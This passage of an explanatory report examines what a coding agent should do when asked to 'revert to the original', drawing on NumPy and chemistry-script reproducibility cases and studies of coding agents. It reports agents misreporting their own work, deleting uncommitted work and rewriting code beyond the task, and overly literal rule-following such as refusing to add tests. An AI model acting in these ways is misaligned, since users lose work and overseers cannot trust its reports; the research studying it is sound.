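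Kern, who takes responsibility for the policy, writes that it promised more than NumPy could deliver. One random-number routine uses a separate linear-algebra library, and replacing that library could produce completely different numbers. Some integers varied in size between systems, so a calculation could overflow on one system but not another, changing every number drawn afterwards. Simulations also process their random numbers with other parts of NumPy, which the policy didn't cover.

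The promise also kept NumPy from improving. Several first-time contributors offered faster or more accurate methods, but most of these would have changed the numbers, so NumPy couldn't accept them. Many of the contributors gave up and left.

NumPy kept its old random number generator, `RandomState`, and added a new one, `Generator`. `RandomState` no longer changes, even to correct wrong values, while `Generator` can change in feature releases if the benefit justifies the disruption. Kern says a much faster way of drawing normally distributed numbers would justify a change, but a small adjustment for a little extra speed would not. People who need to reproduce exact results years later should keep the same version of NumPy and perhaps of the whole operating system.

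This plan worked because the developers knew who depended on the old numbers, namely programmers whose tests used fixed seeds and compared the output with recorded results. An earlier draft of the plan offered a small stable generator only for tests, but the developers found that projects used too many different routines for a small selection to be enough. They also rejected keeping every past version of each method inside NumPy, because it would be hard to maintain and use correctly.

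A coding agent can still change the numbers while trying to improve a program. If it replaces `RandomState(42)` with the more modern `default_rng(42)`, the seed is the same but the results differ. NumPy's *What's New or Different* warns that `Generator` can't reproduce the old normally distributed numbers at all. Speeding up a loop can also change the results. NumPy's *Compatibility policy* says that asking `Generator` for five numbers at once may not give the same five as asking for one at a time, though such differences are rare.

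The new numbers are as random as the old ones, and a simulation's averages should be statistically equivalent, but a test that compares output with stored results may fail. To get the old numbers back, an agent has to restore the generator, the seed and the order of the calls.

### Chemistry scripts that depended on file order

In 2019 chemists in Hawaii found that an unchanged program gave different answers on different operating systems. It was one of the "Willoughby–Hoye" scripts, which Patrick Willoughby, Matthew Jansma and Thomas Hoye published in 2014. Chemists use these scripts to work out a molecule's structure. They measure how its atoms respond in a magnetic field and compare the measurements, called chemical shifts, with values calculated for a proposed structure.

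Many molecules can bend into several shapes. For each shape, the script reads one file of magnetic results and another containing the shape's energy. It then averages the shifts over all the shapes, giving each one a weight proportional to

e^(−E / RT)

where E is the shape's energy above that of the lowest-energy shape, and RT is about 0.59 kilocalories per mole at room temperature. Low-energy shapes therefore count most.

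The original script matched the two kinds of file by their positions in a list, so it gave correct results only if both kinds were in the same order. Otherwise it could apply one shape's weight to another. Suppose a molecule has two shapes, one kilocalorie per mole apart, and the shifts for one carbon atom are 30 in the lower-energy shape and 40 in the other. The correct weights are about 84% and 16%, which give an average of 31.6. With the weights swapped, the script would calculate 38.4.

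The list came from `glob`, a Python routine that finds files by name. It returns them in whatever order the operating system supplies, which varies. ChemistryViews reports that the Hawaii team tested the scripts on Windows 10, Ubuntu 16 and two versions of macOS, and got wrong results on Ubuntu and one version of macOS. According to Vice's *A Code Glitch May Have Caused Errors In More Than 100 Published Studies*, the graduate student Yuheng Luo noticed the problem when his results didn't match those his colleagues had already calculated.

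Python's developers had never promised that `glob` would sort the files. They discussed the case in a forum thread named after the news story, *A Code Glitch May Have Caused Errors In More Than 100 Published Studies*. Participants noted that the documentation had been ambiguous until 2016, when it gained a warning that the order depends on the system. Willoughby had written the script in 2013. He later said that the operating system had handled the sorting properly at the time, according to Computing's *Programming error in a particular set of Python scripts may have affected hundreds of studies*.

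Nobody knows how many published results were wrong. Vice, citing the journal's figures, reported that 158 studies had cited the 2014 paper, but not all of them used the script. Papers rarely name the operating system, so readers usually can't tell which results to recheck.

The repair was short. The corrected script, *nmr-data_compilation.py* (Willoughby, Luo and Sun, 2019), sorts the list of files, then compares the numbers in each pair of file names and stops if they don't match. The comparison is useful because sorting alone wouldn't help if a file were missing. *Nature Protocols*, which had published the original paper, added a correction in an *Addendum* (2020).

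Python's developers considered making `glob` sort its results, which would have protected other programs with the same mistake. One of them measured a slowdown of about 4% in the worst case. Others objected that sorting would encourage people to expect sorted results from similar routines that don't sort, and the developers rejected the change. One suggested that programs should instead take the name of one file and work out the name of its partner.

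If a user asks an agent to revert this script to the original, an exact restoration may give wrong answers on the user's computer. Matching the old output may also be wrong if that output came from an affected system. The agent can restore the old behaviour where it was correct and keep the sorting and the check, but it should tell the user that it has done so.

### Signs that someone needs the exact output

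An agent can often search a project's files to find people or programs that depend on exact output. The table lists some common signs of this dependence and what the agent still has to find out.

| Sign | Where it may appear | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Checksum | Beside a file name or web address in build settings | Whether it protects against attacks or only detects changes |
| Digital signature | In a separate file next to the one it covers | Whether it covers the compressed file or its contents |
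| Stored expected output | In a test folder or published results | Whether the test compares bytes or allows a tolerance |
| Cache key, an identifier for finding a saved result | In build settings | Whether a change breaks anything or only makes the program repeat some work |
| Fixed seed | In simulations, tests and training code | Whether the user needs these particular numbers or any repeatable ones |
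| Pinned version, an exact version that a project requires | In a list of required packages | Whether it preserves exact results or only avoids an incompatible update |

Schwartz explains that a signature named `foo.tar.asc` covers the uncompressed tar file, while `foo.tar.gz.asc` covers the compressed one. GitHub's change in compression would have invalidated a signature on the compressed file, but not one on the uncompressed file, which is the kind kernel.org uses.

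For the summing program, an agent could search the project for the old total, 204815963.271846, the name of the output file, and a hash computed from the old output. If a test file contains the hash, changing one digit of the total will break the test. If the agent finds only a chart caption with the total rounded to two decimals, that caption is not a reason to preserve the later digits.

An output file can also affect a cache that never appears in the summing program's code. Some build systems save each step's result and reuse it if the inputs have the same hash. In the Python thread, one participant mentioned a build service that kept repeating work because `glob` returned the same files in different orders. The output was correct each time but took longer to produce.

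A search can miss dependence that appears only in how a program works. The chemistry script had no checksum or stored answer to show that it depended on file order. The clue was in its code, which matched two lists by position without checking the names. An agent that notices this can run the program several times with the files in shuffled orders to see whether the results change. Reversing the whole list wouldn't be enough, because the two kinds of file would still be in matching order. The Python thread also mentions a tool that shuffles the order in which a computer lists its files, so the agent could run this test without editing the program.

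The people who depend on a file may also keep their checksums somewhere the agent can't see. GitHub's archives broke builds in other people's projects, and glibc's developers never had access to Flash's source code. If the agent finds nothing, it can say which files it searched, but a user who has sent the output to colleagues or published it may know of someone who compares every byte.

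## Do coding agents change too much or read too literally?

An agent may break a checksum if it reads "revert to the original" too loosely, or bring back a crash if it reads the request too literally. The studies below measure both kinds of mistake in other coding work, but none tested how agents interpret this request. Agents often change more than they need to, and sometimes follow a rule even when it defeats the purpose of the task.

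### What users complain about

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed logs of 20,574 real sessions from 1,639 projects. It counted a failure only if the developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. The language model GPT-5.4 read each session and listed possible failures with quotations from the log. In a second pass, it checked whether the quotations supported each possible failure, and kept 16,118 of the 29,896 it had listed. Two experts reviewed 200 of those it kept and judged 93% to be genuine.

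GPT-5.4 then sorted the failures by what had gone wrong. Some fit more than one category, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| What the agent did | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction | 38.3% | Turned a small change to one database column into a full migration workflow |
| Misread the developer's intent | 27.0% | Built an endlessly scrolling list when the developer wanted separate pages |
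| Misreported its own work | 22.6% | Called a feature complete just before it failed in use |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% | Added a test that expected the wrong year |
| Misdiagnosed the problem | 11.6% | Blamed old settings for errors in the current files |
| Did something nobody had requested | 10.2% | Changed a slide's format when the developer had only asked about it |
| Ran a faulty command | 2.9% | Used the wrong syntax for the computer's command line |

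In 90.5% of cases, the developer lost only effort and trust. Another 8.4% caused damage that was easy to reverse, and 11 cases (0.07%) caused damage that was hard to reverse. In one of those 11, the agent rewrote Git history and deleted uncommitted work. These shares are uncertain because GPT-5.4's severity ratings matched the experts' only 64% of the time. Damage may have been low partly because developers were watching closely. Only 9.3% of the failures in the logs had a visible resolution, and in 91.5% of those, the agent fixed the problem only after the developer objected.

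These figures can't show whether agents more often interpret requests too loosely or too literally. "Misread intent" covers any wrong guess about what the developer wanted, so it could include both an agent that restored the summing loop along with its crash and one that decided the new total was close enough.

The logs also leave out developers who fixed or undid the agent's work without comment. Tang and colleagues suggest that clicking an undo button is often easier than describing a rollback. They expect violated instructions and unrequested changes to draw more complaints than small coding errors. Over-literal results may draw fewer complaints, since the agent did what the user said, but that is a guess.

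Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of failures per user message fell. Broken instructions grew as a share of those failures, while unrequested actions shrank.

### Repairs that change too much

Researchers can measure unnecessary editing directly if they know the smallest correct change. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) put one or two small faults into each of 400 short Python functions and asked language models to repair them. The smallest correct change was to reverse the faults. Half of these reversals changed a single token, and none touched more than two lines.

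They compared each repair with the minimal one:

excess = d(model's repair, faulty code) − d(minimal repair, faulty code)

Here d is the number of token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one version into the other, divided by the length of the longer version. If the minimal fix replaces one token in a 100-token function and the model replaces 20, the excess is 0.20 − 0.01 = 0.19. This is close to the average of 0.195 that Zhu and colleagues found across 50 combinations of models and settings.

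In one case, the minimal fix changed a single line. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, including input checks and code for handling missing values. Both versions passed all five tests.

Adding the words "but keep as much of the original code as possible" to the request lowered the average excess to 0.131, about two-thirds of its earlier level. The share of functions the models repaired also rose by 2.3 percentage points. At a high reasoning setting, GPT-5.5's excess fell from 0.299 to 0.159. Claude Opus 4.7 already made small edits without the instruction.

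Zhu and colleagues checked 100 of the larger repairs and found unnecessary edits in 82% of those they could judge. The rest were valid alternative fixes.

They also used a language model to classify 530 repairs that passed the tests but changed far more than necessary. Of these, 64% added broad checks or fallbacks and 63% reworked the calculation. About 35% changed the function's outputs or its effects on other data. An agent that reconstructs an old function by hand could make the same kind of change, and the project's tests might not catch it.

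### Training a model to leave code alone

In *PAFT*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained models on 1,535 pairs of faulty and repaired programs. Ordinary fine-tuning gives every token of the repaired program the same weight. PAFT doubles the weight of tokens that also appear in matching parts of the faulty program, which trains the model more strongly to copy code that should stay. It also trains on both the prompt and the answer, and starts each pass through the data with the smallest repairs.

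The table shows results for one small model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, on real bugs in Java programs.

| Method | Repairs that passed the tests on one attempt | Average characters changed |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5.8% | 142.9 |
| Original model, asked for "the minimal change" | 8.3% | 148.6 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 6.1% | 93.5 |
| PAFT, copied tokens count double | 10.1% | 80.7 |
| PAFT, copied tokens count four times | 8.2% | 106.9 |

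The averages include only the bugs each method repaired, so each row covers a somewhat different set. Even so, PAFT made smaller edits and repaired more bugs than ordinary fine-tuning. Raising the weight further made both results worse. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the model learning too much about copying and too little about repair.

Asking for a minimal change didn't reduce the average edit size here, although a similar instruction worked in Zhu and colleagues' tests, including on many smaller models. The two studies used different wording, programming languages and bugs, so we can't tell which difference mattered.

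Zhu and colleagues also trained a small Qwen model by reinforcement learning. When they rewarded it only for passing the tests, it repaired 73.5% of the programs with an average excess of 0.189. When they also subtracted the excess from the reward, it repaired more programs (78.2%) with a smaller average excess (0.050). This reward requires a known minimal repair, which a user's request rarely includes.

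### Following a rule too literally

Some newer models are also more literal. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, it warned that prompts written for earlier models could give unexpected results, because those models had interpreted instructions loosely or skipped parts of them, while Opus 4.7 takes them literally. In its migration advice, Anthropic adds that the model won't extend an instruction from one item to another or infer requests that the user didn't make. If a user asked such a model to restore the loop in one file, it might leave the same change in place in a second file, whether or not the user wanted both restored.

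Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* also lists literal instruction following as one way Claude Sonnet 5 differs from its predecessor. These notes describe a tendency but don't measure how often it causes problems.

Xu and Wu (2026) measured this in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*. They built 40 small Python projects, each with an instruction file (standing rules that an agent reads at the start of a session) that contradicted the existing code. For example, the file might require `print` for progress messages when all the code used Python's logging system. They had Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI add a feature to each project.

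The agents followed the file in 90.1% of their choices, sometimes despite noticing the conflict. Claude Code mentioned the conflict in 79 of 80 final replies, but in those same runs it still followed the file in 86.2% of its choices.

Codex CLI went further in 20 of its 80 runs and rewrote existing code to match the file. These runs removed a median of 198 lines, and the projects' original tests then failed in 17 of the 20. Here the agent changed too much because it followed a rule too literally, so one problem can cause the other.

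Xu and Wu then added a sentence to the user's instruction file, telling the agent to follow the existing code when the documentation conflicted with it. The share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%, no agent rewrote existing code, and the tests passed in every run.

It is less clear that the agents' first choices were wrong. Xu and Wu designed the projects so that the file was out of date, but a real team might have recently written the rule because it wants to abandon the old convention. In that case, the added sentence would make the agent follow the wrong source. The agents also worked unattended, so Claude Code could report the conflict only after finishing.

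A rule against changing tests can cause similar trouble. Faros AI's *Why AI coding agents actually fail (it's not the model)* describes a trial of six models on 100 programming tasks, in which a language model judged the results against checklists. Of about 4,000 failed requirements, the largest group with a common explanation was 247 cases in which an agent misread an instruction or applied it too literally. The main cause was the line "DO NOT MODIFY: Tests, configuration files", which appeared in every prompt.

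Some tasks called for new tests, but several agents took the line to mean they couldn't add any, or wrote good tests in a temporary folder where nobody would find them. In one project, this reading accounted for 52 failures. Claude Opus 4.7, the best model overall, had 63 of the 247.

Faros AI sells tools for comparing agents, ran each model only once, and relied on a language model to explain the failures. The 247 cases are about 6% of the total, and some are debatable examples of reading too literally. An agent that refuses to update an existing test is obeying a clear ban, so the prompt is at fault. Refusing to add a test is a better example. Another 141 failures came from leftover scratch files and unrelated edits, so agents also changed too much in the same set of tasks.

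The ban is meant to stop agents from deleting tests that their code fails. A narrower rule would forbid weakening tests but allow adding new ones. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), a census of instruction files, found that only about 5% of projects had rules against weakening tests to make them pass.

### What could push an agent either way?

Agents that follow some rules too literally still break many others. *OCTOBENCH* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 217 coding tasks, with an average of 33 instruction-following checks per task. The models passed 80% to 86% of the individual checks, but passed every check in only 10% to 28% of the tasks. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) found that agents given files of instructions follow some instructions consistently and never follow others. An average compliance rate can therefore hide both overly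 literal compliance and broken rules.

Training may explain some of the excess editing. A reward for passing tests doesn't penalise 60 unnecessary lines, and in Zhu and colleagues' experiment, a small model trained with only this reward still made large edits. The experiment didn't examine how developers trained commercial models, so extending this explanation to them is conjecture.

Anthropic says it trained its Claude 4 models to follow instructions more precisely, and that users who liked the extra work earlier models did may now have to ask for it. This fits the later warnings about literal reading, but Anthropic's notes don't show that the training caused it.

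Xu and Wu offer a more specific explanation for why agents follow outdated instruction files. Developers train models to prioritize instructions over tool output, so that text hidden in a web page can't take control of an agent. Agent software presents the instruction file as instructions, and Claude Code includes a statement that the model "MUST follow them exactly as written". The model sees the project's code only as output from a file-reading tool, so the model gives the code lower priority.

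The results fit this explanation but don't establish it. Xu and Wu never changed how the agent received the file or the code. They added a one-sentence instruction on which one to prefer, and that would probably work whatever the cause.

If they are right, requests to revert could have the same problem. The model receives "revert to the original" as an instruction, but the evidence of what the user needs, such as a chart that rounds the total or a test that compares every byte, is usually in files that the agent has to open. An agent might follow the most literal reading of the request and give that evidence too little weight.

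Standing instructions could also push the agent toward either mistake. A rule never to change numerical results might make it restore the slow loop for a rough draft. A rule to keep the code fast might make it keep the library routine even when the user has published the old total. The FESOM2 team's ban on improvements suited a port whose tests could miss mistakes for months, but the same rule would stop an agent from keeping the crash fix.

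Adding more rules can also make agents less efficient. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) found that instruction files made four agents take more steps and cost more to run, with no significant change in how many tasks they completed. Anthropic reports in *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* that it removed more than 80% of Claude Code's built-in instructions for its newer models, with no measurable loss on its coding tests. Neither result shows whether shorter instructions make agents less literal.

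The closest experiment to a revert request is Laban, Schnabel and Neville's, in which models tried to reverse their own edits. The instructions specified what to reverse, so the experiment tested whether a model could do it, not whether it understood what the user wanted. A direct test could give agents the same request, "revert to the original", in pairs of projects. In one project, an automatic check would compare every byte of the output. In the other, the user would need only a rounded total and the new code's speed. An agent that always restored the old code would fail in the second project, and one that always accepted a tiny difference in output would fail in the first.

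## How should an agent decide what kind of sameness the user wants?

Neither always restoring the old code nor always accepting a tiny difference works, so an agent has to judge each request separately. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, rules out both fixed habits, but it doesn't settle how much risk justifies asking a question or doing a laborious restoration. The agent has to weigh the risk against the effort of asking or restoring.

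### What OpenAI asks of its models

The latest edition of OpenAI's Model Spec, published on 29 October 2026, has faithfulness to human intent as its first value. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, explains this as understanding what people actually want instead of following their instructions word for word. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, this matters because models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address.

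The new edition of OpenAI's Model Spec limits how loosely a model may read an instruction such as "revert to the original". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage that criticises models that follow instructions "only literally", but also warns that a model undermines people if it "privately decides" what they really want. A model may point out consequences that the user has overlooked, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision the user has already made.

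So in the summing program, the agent may explain that the two totals differ only by rounding and that the old loop is slower. But it must not keep the fast routine on the assumption that the user would agree after hearing this.

In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI (2025) was more specific about unclear requests, telling its models to make a safe guess if they could, state their assumptions, and ask questions where appropriate. An agent that could act in the world had to keep the expected irreversible harm from a misunderstanding low. In one example, a user wants old promotional emails deleted, and the model offers to archive them instead so that the user can get them back. OpenAI also recommended making backups before any irreversible step, which for a revert means saving the current files first.

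Mowshowitz reports that in the latest edition, OpenAI changed the guidance on side effects from a rule that nobody can override to a default that users can. A user could therefore tell the agent to revert everything without keeping a copy, but the word "revert" alone doesn't amount to that instruction.

The Model Spec also affects how an agent treats what it finds in a project. In the 2025 edition, text returned by a tool had no authority of its own, and a coding agent reads files through tools. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a clarification that such text can have implicit authority when this fits the user's intent and avoids unintended side effects. The 2026 edition adds a section called "consider context carefully", which, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), explains how conversations, memories and other evidence should inform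 a model's view of what people intend. A test that compares output byte for byte is good evidence of what the user needs, even though it isn't an instruction to the agent. Agents that treated project files as evidence might avoid the mistake Xu and Wu observed, in which agents followed an outdated rule despite the code in front of them.

One rule in the 2025 edition is that a later message replaces an earlier one that it contradicts, but if the model can't tell whether the user has changed the subject, it should assume that the earlier context still matters. This rule applies to the running example but doesn't resolve it. The user first asked for a faster program and then asked for the original. The second request may cancel the first, in which case speed no longer matters, or it may be a follow-up from a user who still wants speed and objects only to the new total.

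The Spec describes how OpenAI intends its models to behave, and Constantin notes that the company admits they "do not yet fully reflect" it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the guidance on side effects a rubric, a list of considerations for the model to balance against finishing the task quickly and well.

### Why take "original" at its word?

The user may need the original restored bit for bit for a reason the agent can't see. OpenAI makes the general point that a model rarely knows a user's full situation or what the user will do with the result. For example, someone who types "revert" may have just seen an automatic check fail and not thought it worth explaining.

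This is a good reason to look for hidden dependence, and to assume more of it when the user has published or shared the output. It doesn't justify restoring the old output every time, because a rollback can break things too. The risk depends largely on how long each version has been in use. If the agent replaced the loop ten minutes ago, almost anything that relies on the exact total relies on the old one. If the library routine has run every night for a year, a year of stored totals came from the new version, and restoring the loop is more likely to break something than keeping the routine.

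Exact restoration is also easy to check. The agent compares two hashes, and the user doesn't need to understand floating point or trust the agent's judgment. A claim of numerical equivalence depends on a tolerance, a set of inputs and a reference. The agent that wrote the new code often chooses all three, which is a poor arrangement given how often developers in Tang and colleagues' logs objected that an agent had misreported its own work.

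A matching hash doesn't show that the agent picked the right version. A mismatch doesn't show how large the difference is, since a changed last bit and a completely wrong total both produce one. Easy checking is a strong argument for copying stored source files, where a match is achievable, but a weak one for demanding identical output from a machine that can't produce it.

The agent should also respect the user's authority, because the program belongs to the user. They may want the old code back simply because it is familiar, and they don't owe the agent a reason. An agent that keeps its own version because the numbers are close enough has overruled them. If the user says "I want those exact digits, even if it takes all night", the agent should mention any serious drawback once and then do it. But a bare "revert to the original" often leaves it unclear what the user decided. Restoring the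 old code exactly could bring back a crash they never knew about, which would respect their choice no better than keeping a routine they wanted gone.

### Why serve the purpose instead?

Exact output can take a lot of time to produce, and a user who reads the total off a chart doesn't benefit from it. Reproducible software can run several times slower, as OPEN-1B's did, and rebuilding an old set of compilers and libraries can take a person hours.

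An agent can easily overestimate the drawbacks of exact restoration, however. Copying a stored file takes seconds. The work on the new version is already done, so it shouldn't affect the decision. Machine time also often matters less than a person's time. For example, nobody has to wait if the old loop adds a minute to a job that runs at three in the morning.

After a move to a different type of processor, the old source code may no longer produce bit-identical output under any available setting. An agent that insists on it may search indefinitely or falsely report success. But before calling exact restoration impossible, the agent should check whether the old machine is still running, whether the user has an image of the old software, and whether the old output file is in a backup. If the user needs the old numbers but not a program that can reproduce them, restoring that file is exact and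 takes very little work.

A literal revert can also discard improvements, such as the fix for empty files. Saving the new version first largely solves this, because the user can then restore the improvement with one command. But the user has to know about the saved copy and be there to use it.

These arguments mostly apply to different situations. When the agent has the old source text and nobody has edited the file since, "original" should normally mean the old bytes. When hardware or libraries have changed, reproducing identical output may take hours or be impossible, so the agent should have some evidence that somebody needs it before trying.

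### A procedure

1. Work out which version the user means. Recent edits usually narrow this down. A user who complains about the total just after the agent changed the loop almost certainly means the loop as it was before that change. If two candidates remain and the user would notice the difference, ask.
2. Save the current state and check whether anyone has edited the file since the agent did. If not, copy the stored text back. Otherwise, reverse only the agent's edit, and ask the user about any conflict.
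3. Run the restored program and compare its output with the old output. If the bits match, the agent doesn't need a tolerance and can go straight to its report.
4. If they don't match, or if going back would cost the user something valuable, search for signs that someone relies on the exact output, such as a checksum or a stored expected result.
5. Find out whether the old bits are attainable. Running the old code twice on the present machine is a good start. If the two runs differ, restoring the text can't guarantee any particular result. If they agree with each other but not with the stored output, something underneath the program has probably changed.
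6. Restore the exact result, deliver an equivalent, ask, or offer both, depending on the costs.
7. Tell the user which version the agent restored, what it left changed, and which kind of sameness it checked.

If an agent first tries to restore the original by copying it, which takes a few seconds, it may not need to ask whether the user wants bit-for-bit identical output. Many users couldn't answer that question anyway, because they have never had to distinguish identical bits from close numbers. It is better to ask about their situation in a way that someone who knows nothing about rounding can answer, such as "Does anything compare this file with the earlier one, or do you only read the total?"

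Offering both means restoring one version and saving the other where the user can find it. The agent still has to choose which one will run, since the user may not read its message until the next day. It should usually choose the old version, because the user asked for it, unless that version would do harm overnight, such as by crashing or overwriting data.

### When is a question worth the interruption?

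A rough calculation can help with the sixth step. Let *p* be the chance that the user needs exactness, *E* the loss if they need it and don't get it, and *C* the cost of providing it when they don't need it. *C* covers slower programs and lost improvements as well as the work itself. The average costs are then

- *pE* for delivering an equivalent
- (1 − *p*)*C* for restoring the exact result

Asking takes perhaps 0.1 hours (six minutes) of the user's time to read the question, find the answer and get back to work. The figures in the table are illustrative and are in hours of the user's time.

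| Situation | *p* | *E* | *C* | Equivalent | Exact | Asking | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact output means rebuilding the old software | 0.1 | 20 | 1 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | Ask |
| The old file is one command away | 0.1 | 20 | 0.02 | 2 | 0.018 | 0.1 | Restore exactly |
| Exact output takes most of a day, and little depends on it | 0.01 | 2 | 6 | 0.02 | 5.94 | 0.1 | Deliver the equivalent and say so |

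The first two situations have the same risk and the same possible loss. They differ only in the burden of exactness, which is why asking is worthwhile in one and wastes the user's time in the other. When exactness is less of a burden than a question, asking is never the best choice, whatever the value of *p*.

The agent doesn't need a precise estimate of *p* either. If a question costs *q* hours, asking is best whenever

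*q*/*E* < *p* < 1 − *q*/*C*

In the first row, asking is worthwhile for any *p* between 0.5% and 90%, so an agent that can't tell whether the risk is 3% or 30% should still ask. In the last row, asking becomes worthwhile once *p* passes 5%.

If the agent can't ask, because it is working overnight for example, it should restore the exact result when

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *E*)

This threshold is about 5% in the first row, 0.1% in the second and 75% in the third. Below the threshold, insisting on identical bits is a mistake on average, though it will occasionally turn out to be right.

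The formula assumes that an attempt at exactness succeeds. Suppose it succeeds only with probability *s*, and that the user loses *C* if it fails, plus *E* if they needed the old bits. The rule then becomes *ps* > *C* / (*C* + *E*). With *p* = 0.5, *E* = 20 and *C* = 6, a rebuild is worth trying only if its chance of working is above about 46%. If the old bits can't be recovered, *s* is zero and trying isn't worthwhile for any values of *p* and *E*.

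Searching the project changes *p*, but perhaps less than an agent would expect. Say *p* starts at 0.1, and the search finds a sign of dependence in 80% of projects that need exactness and in 5% of those that don't. An empty search lowers *p* to

(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 0.023

That is still far above 0.5%, so in the first row the agent should ask even after finding no sign. If it finds one, *p* rises to about 0.64, which is still uncertain because a checksum in a build file, for example, might be left over from a step nobody runs any more.

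The user can also give a wrong answer. Few people know every program that reads their files, and someone may say "close is fine" without knowing that a colleague's script compares hashes. If a share *w* of answers are wrong in either direction, the expected loss from asking is *q* + *w*(*pE* + (1 − *p*)*C*). In the first row, asking is the best choice until *w* reaches about 28%.

OpenAI warned in 2025 that asking users to confirm trivial actions could train them to approve everything automatically. A pointless question may therefore lead to a careless answer to an important one later. Asking also takes more than six minutes if the user has gone home and the agent has to stop until morning. If the user loses three hours to the delay, the better choice in the first row is to restore the exact result, keep the new version, and leave a note.

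The calculation has two weaknesses that better numbers wouldn't fully solve. First, the agent estimates *p* itself, so an agent that tends to favour its own code could justify keeping it by calling the risk small. It should therefore be able to name its evidence for a low estimate, such as a search of the test folder or something the user said. Second, part of *E* may fall on people outside the conversation, as it did when GitHub's change stopped other people's builds. A user can accept a risk for their own chart but may not be in a position to accept it for everyone who downloads their files.

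### Four requests

In the summing program example, the user has just seen the total change and says "revert to the original". The old loop is in version control, so the second row of the table applies and the agent should restore the loop without asking. This also brings back the old total, digit for digit, because nothing else on the machine has changed.

The fix for empty files is harder. Nobody asked for it, so the user might reasonably want every trace of the agent's work removed. But the complaint was about the total, and the fix doesn't affect the total. Keeping it is acceptable on nearly every plausible reading, while removing it could mean no chart tomorrow. The agent should keep it, unless something in the project checks the source file itself, and make it easy to remove. It could report:

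"I restored your original loop, and the total is 204815963.271846 again. I kept one change, which stops the program crashing on empty files, but I can remove that too. The faster version is on the branch `fast-sum`. Its total is 0.000002 lower because it adds the readings in a different order."

A user who wanted the old results at the new speed now knows the choice is between the original and the fast version. If they pick the fast version, the agent still has it.

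**A signed release file.** An agent has rebuilt a software archive, and the user asks for the original. The archive has a digital signature, a code that lets anyone verify that the file came from the holder of a private key and hasn't changed since. Here *p* is close to 1. With *p* = 0.99, *E* = 20 and *C* = 0.02, an equivalent file loses 19.8 hours on average and the exact one loses almost no time, so the agent has no reason to ask.

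The agent should copy the archive from a backup or from the place where the user published it, then verify the signature. Rebuilding it from the same source files may not reproduce it exactly, because archives commonly record when each file was last modified, and compression can vary. If no copy survives, a rebuild is still worth trying, since verifying the signature will show whether it succeeded.

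If the rebuild doesn't reproduce the original archive, only the owner of the key should decide whether to sign the new one and issue it as a new release. If the agent signed it, the signature check would pass, but anyone who had recorded the old file's checksum would see an unexplained change that looks like tampering.

A research group has moved its climate model to a new supercomputer and asks the agent to "get the original results back". The processors and compiler are different, so bit-identical results are probably unattainable. The agent might spend six hours trying old compiler settings with little chance of success, while the group probably only wants to know that the model still simulates the same climate. This case resembles the third row, and *s* is also close to zero. The agent should run an ensemble test and report the result as statistical equivalence.

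Two details would change this. If the group is studying one particular storm from an old run, no ensemble on the new machine can reproduce it, so the group needs either the stored output or the old computer. If half of an experiment is already finished on the old machine, the two halves have to meet Keller and colleagues' stricter standard of a comparable climate. Falling short could waste months of work, so before porting anything, the agent should ask whether the group can finish the experiment on the old machine.

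When a researcher asks for "the original code, so that it gives the numbers in the paper", the original is the version used for the paper, which may be many commits old. The agent can look for a tagged release or a commit from around the submission date, then run it to check that it reproduces the published table.

Suppose the libraries have changed since then and the output now differs in the tenth decimal place, but the table prints only three decimal places. The chance that this changes a given printed value is roughly the size of the difference divided by the place value of the last printed digit, or 10⁻¹⁰ / 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷. For a table with 200 entries, the chance that any printed value changes is about one in 50,000. The agent can also compare all 200 printed values.

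If they match, the researcher probably has everything they need. But some journals and collaborators may compare the complete output files, and reproducing those files bit for bit would mean rebuilding the old libraries. The agent should therefore ask whether anyone will compare the complete files, which is the case in the first row of the table.

If one entry doesn't match, the agent shouldn't adjust the code to force a match. The published number may reflect an error that a newer library has corrected, or the table may come from a run with settings that nobody saved. The agent can rerun the old code with the old libraries to find out which. If that run prints the published value, the library change is responsible, and the researcher can decide whether the paper needs a correction. If it doesn't, the agent may have the wrong commit and should say that it hasn't yet found the original.
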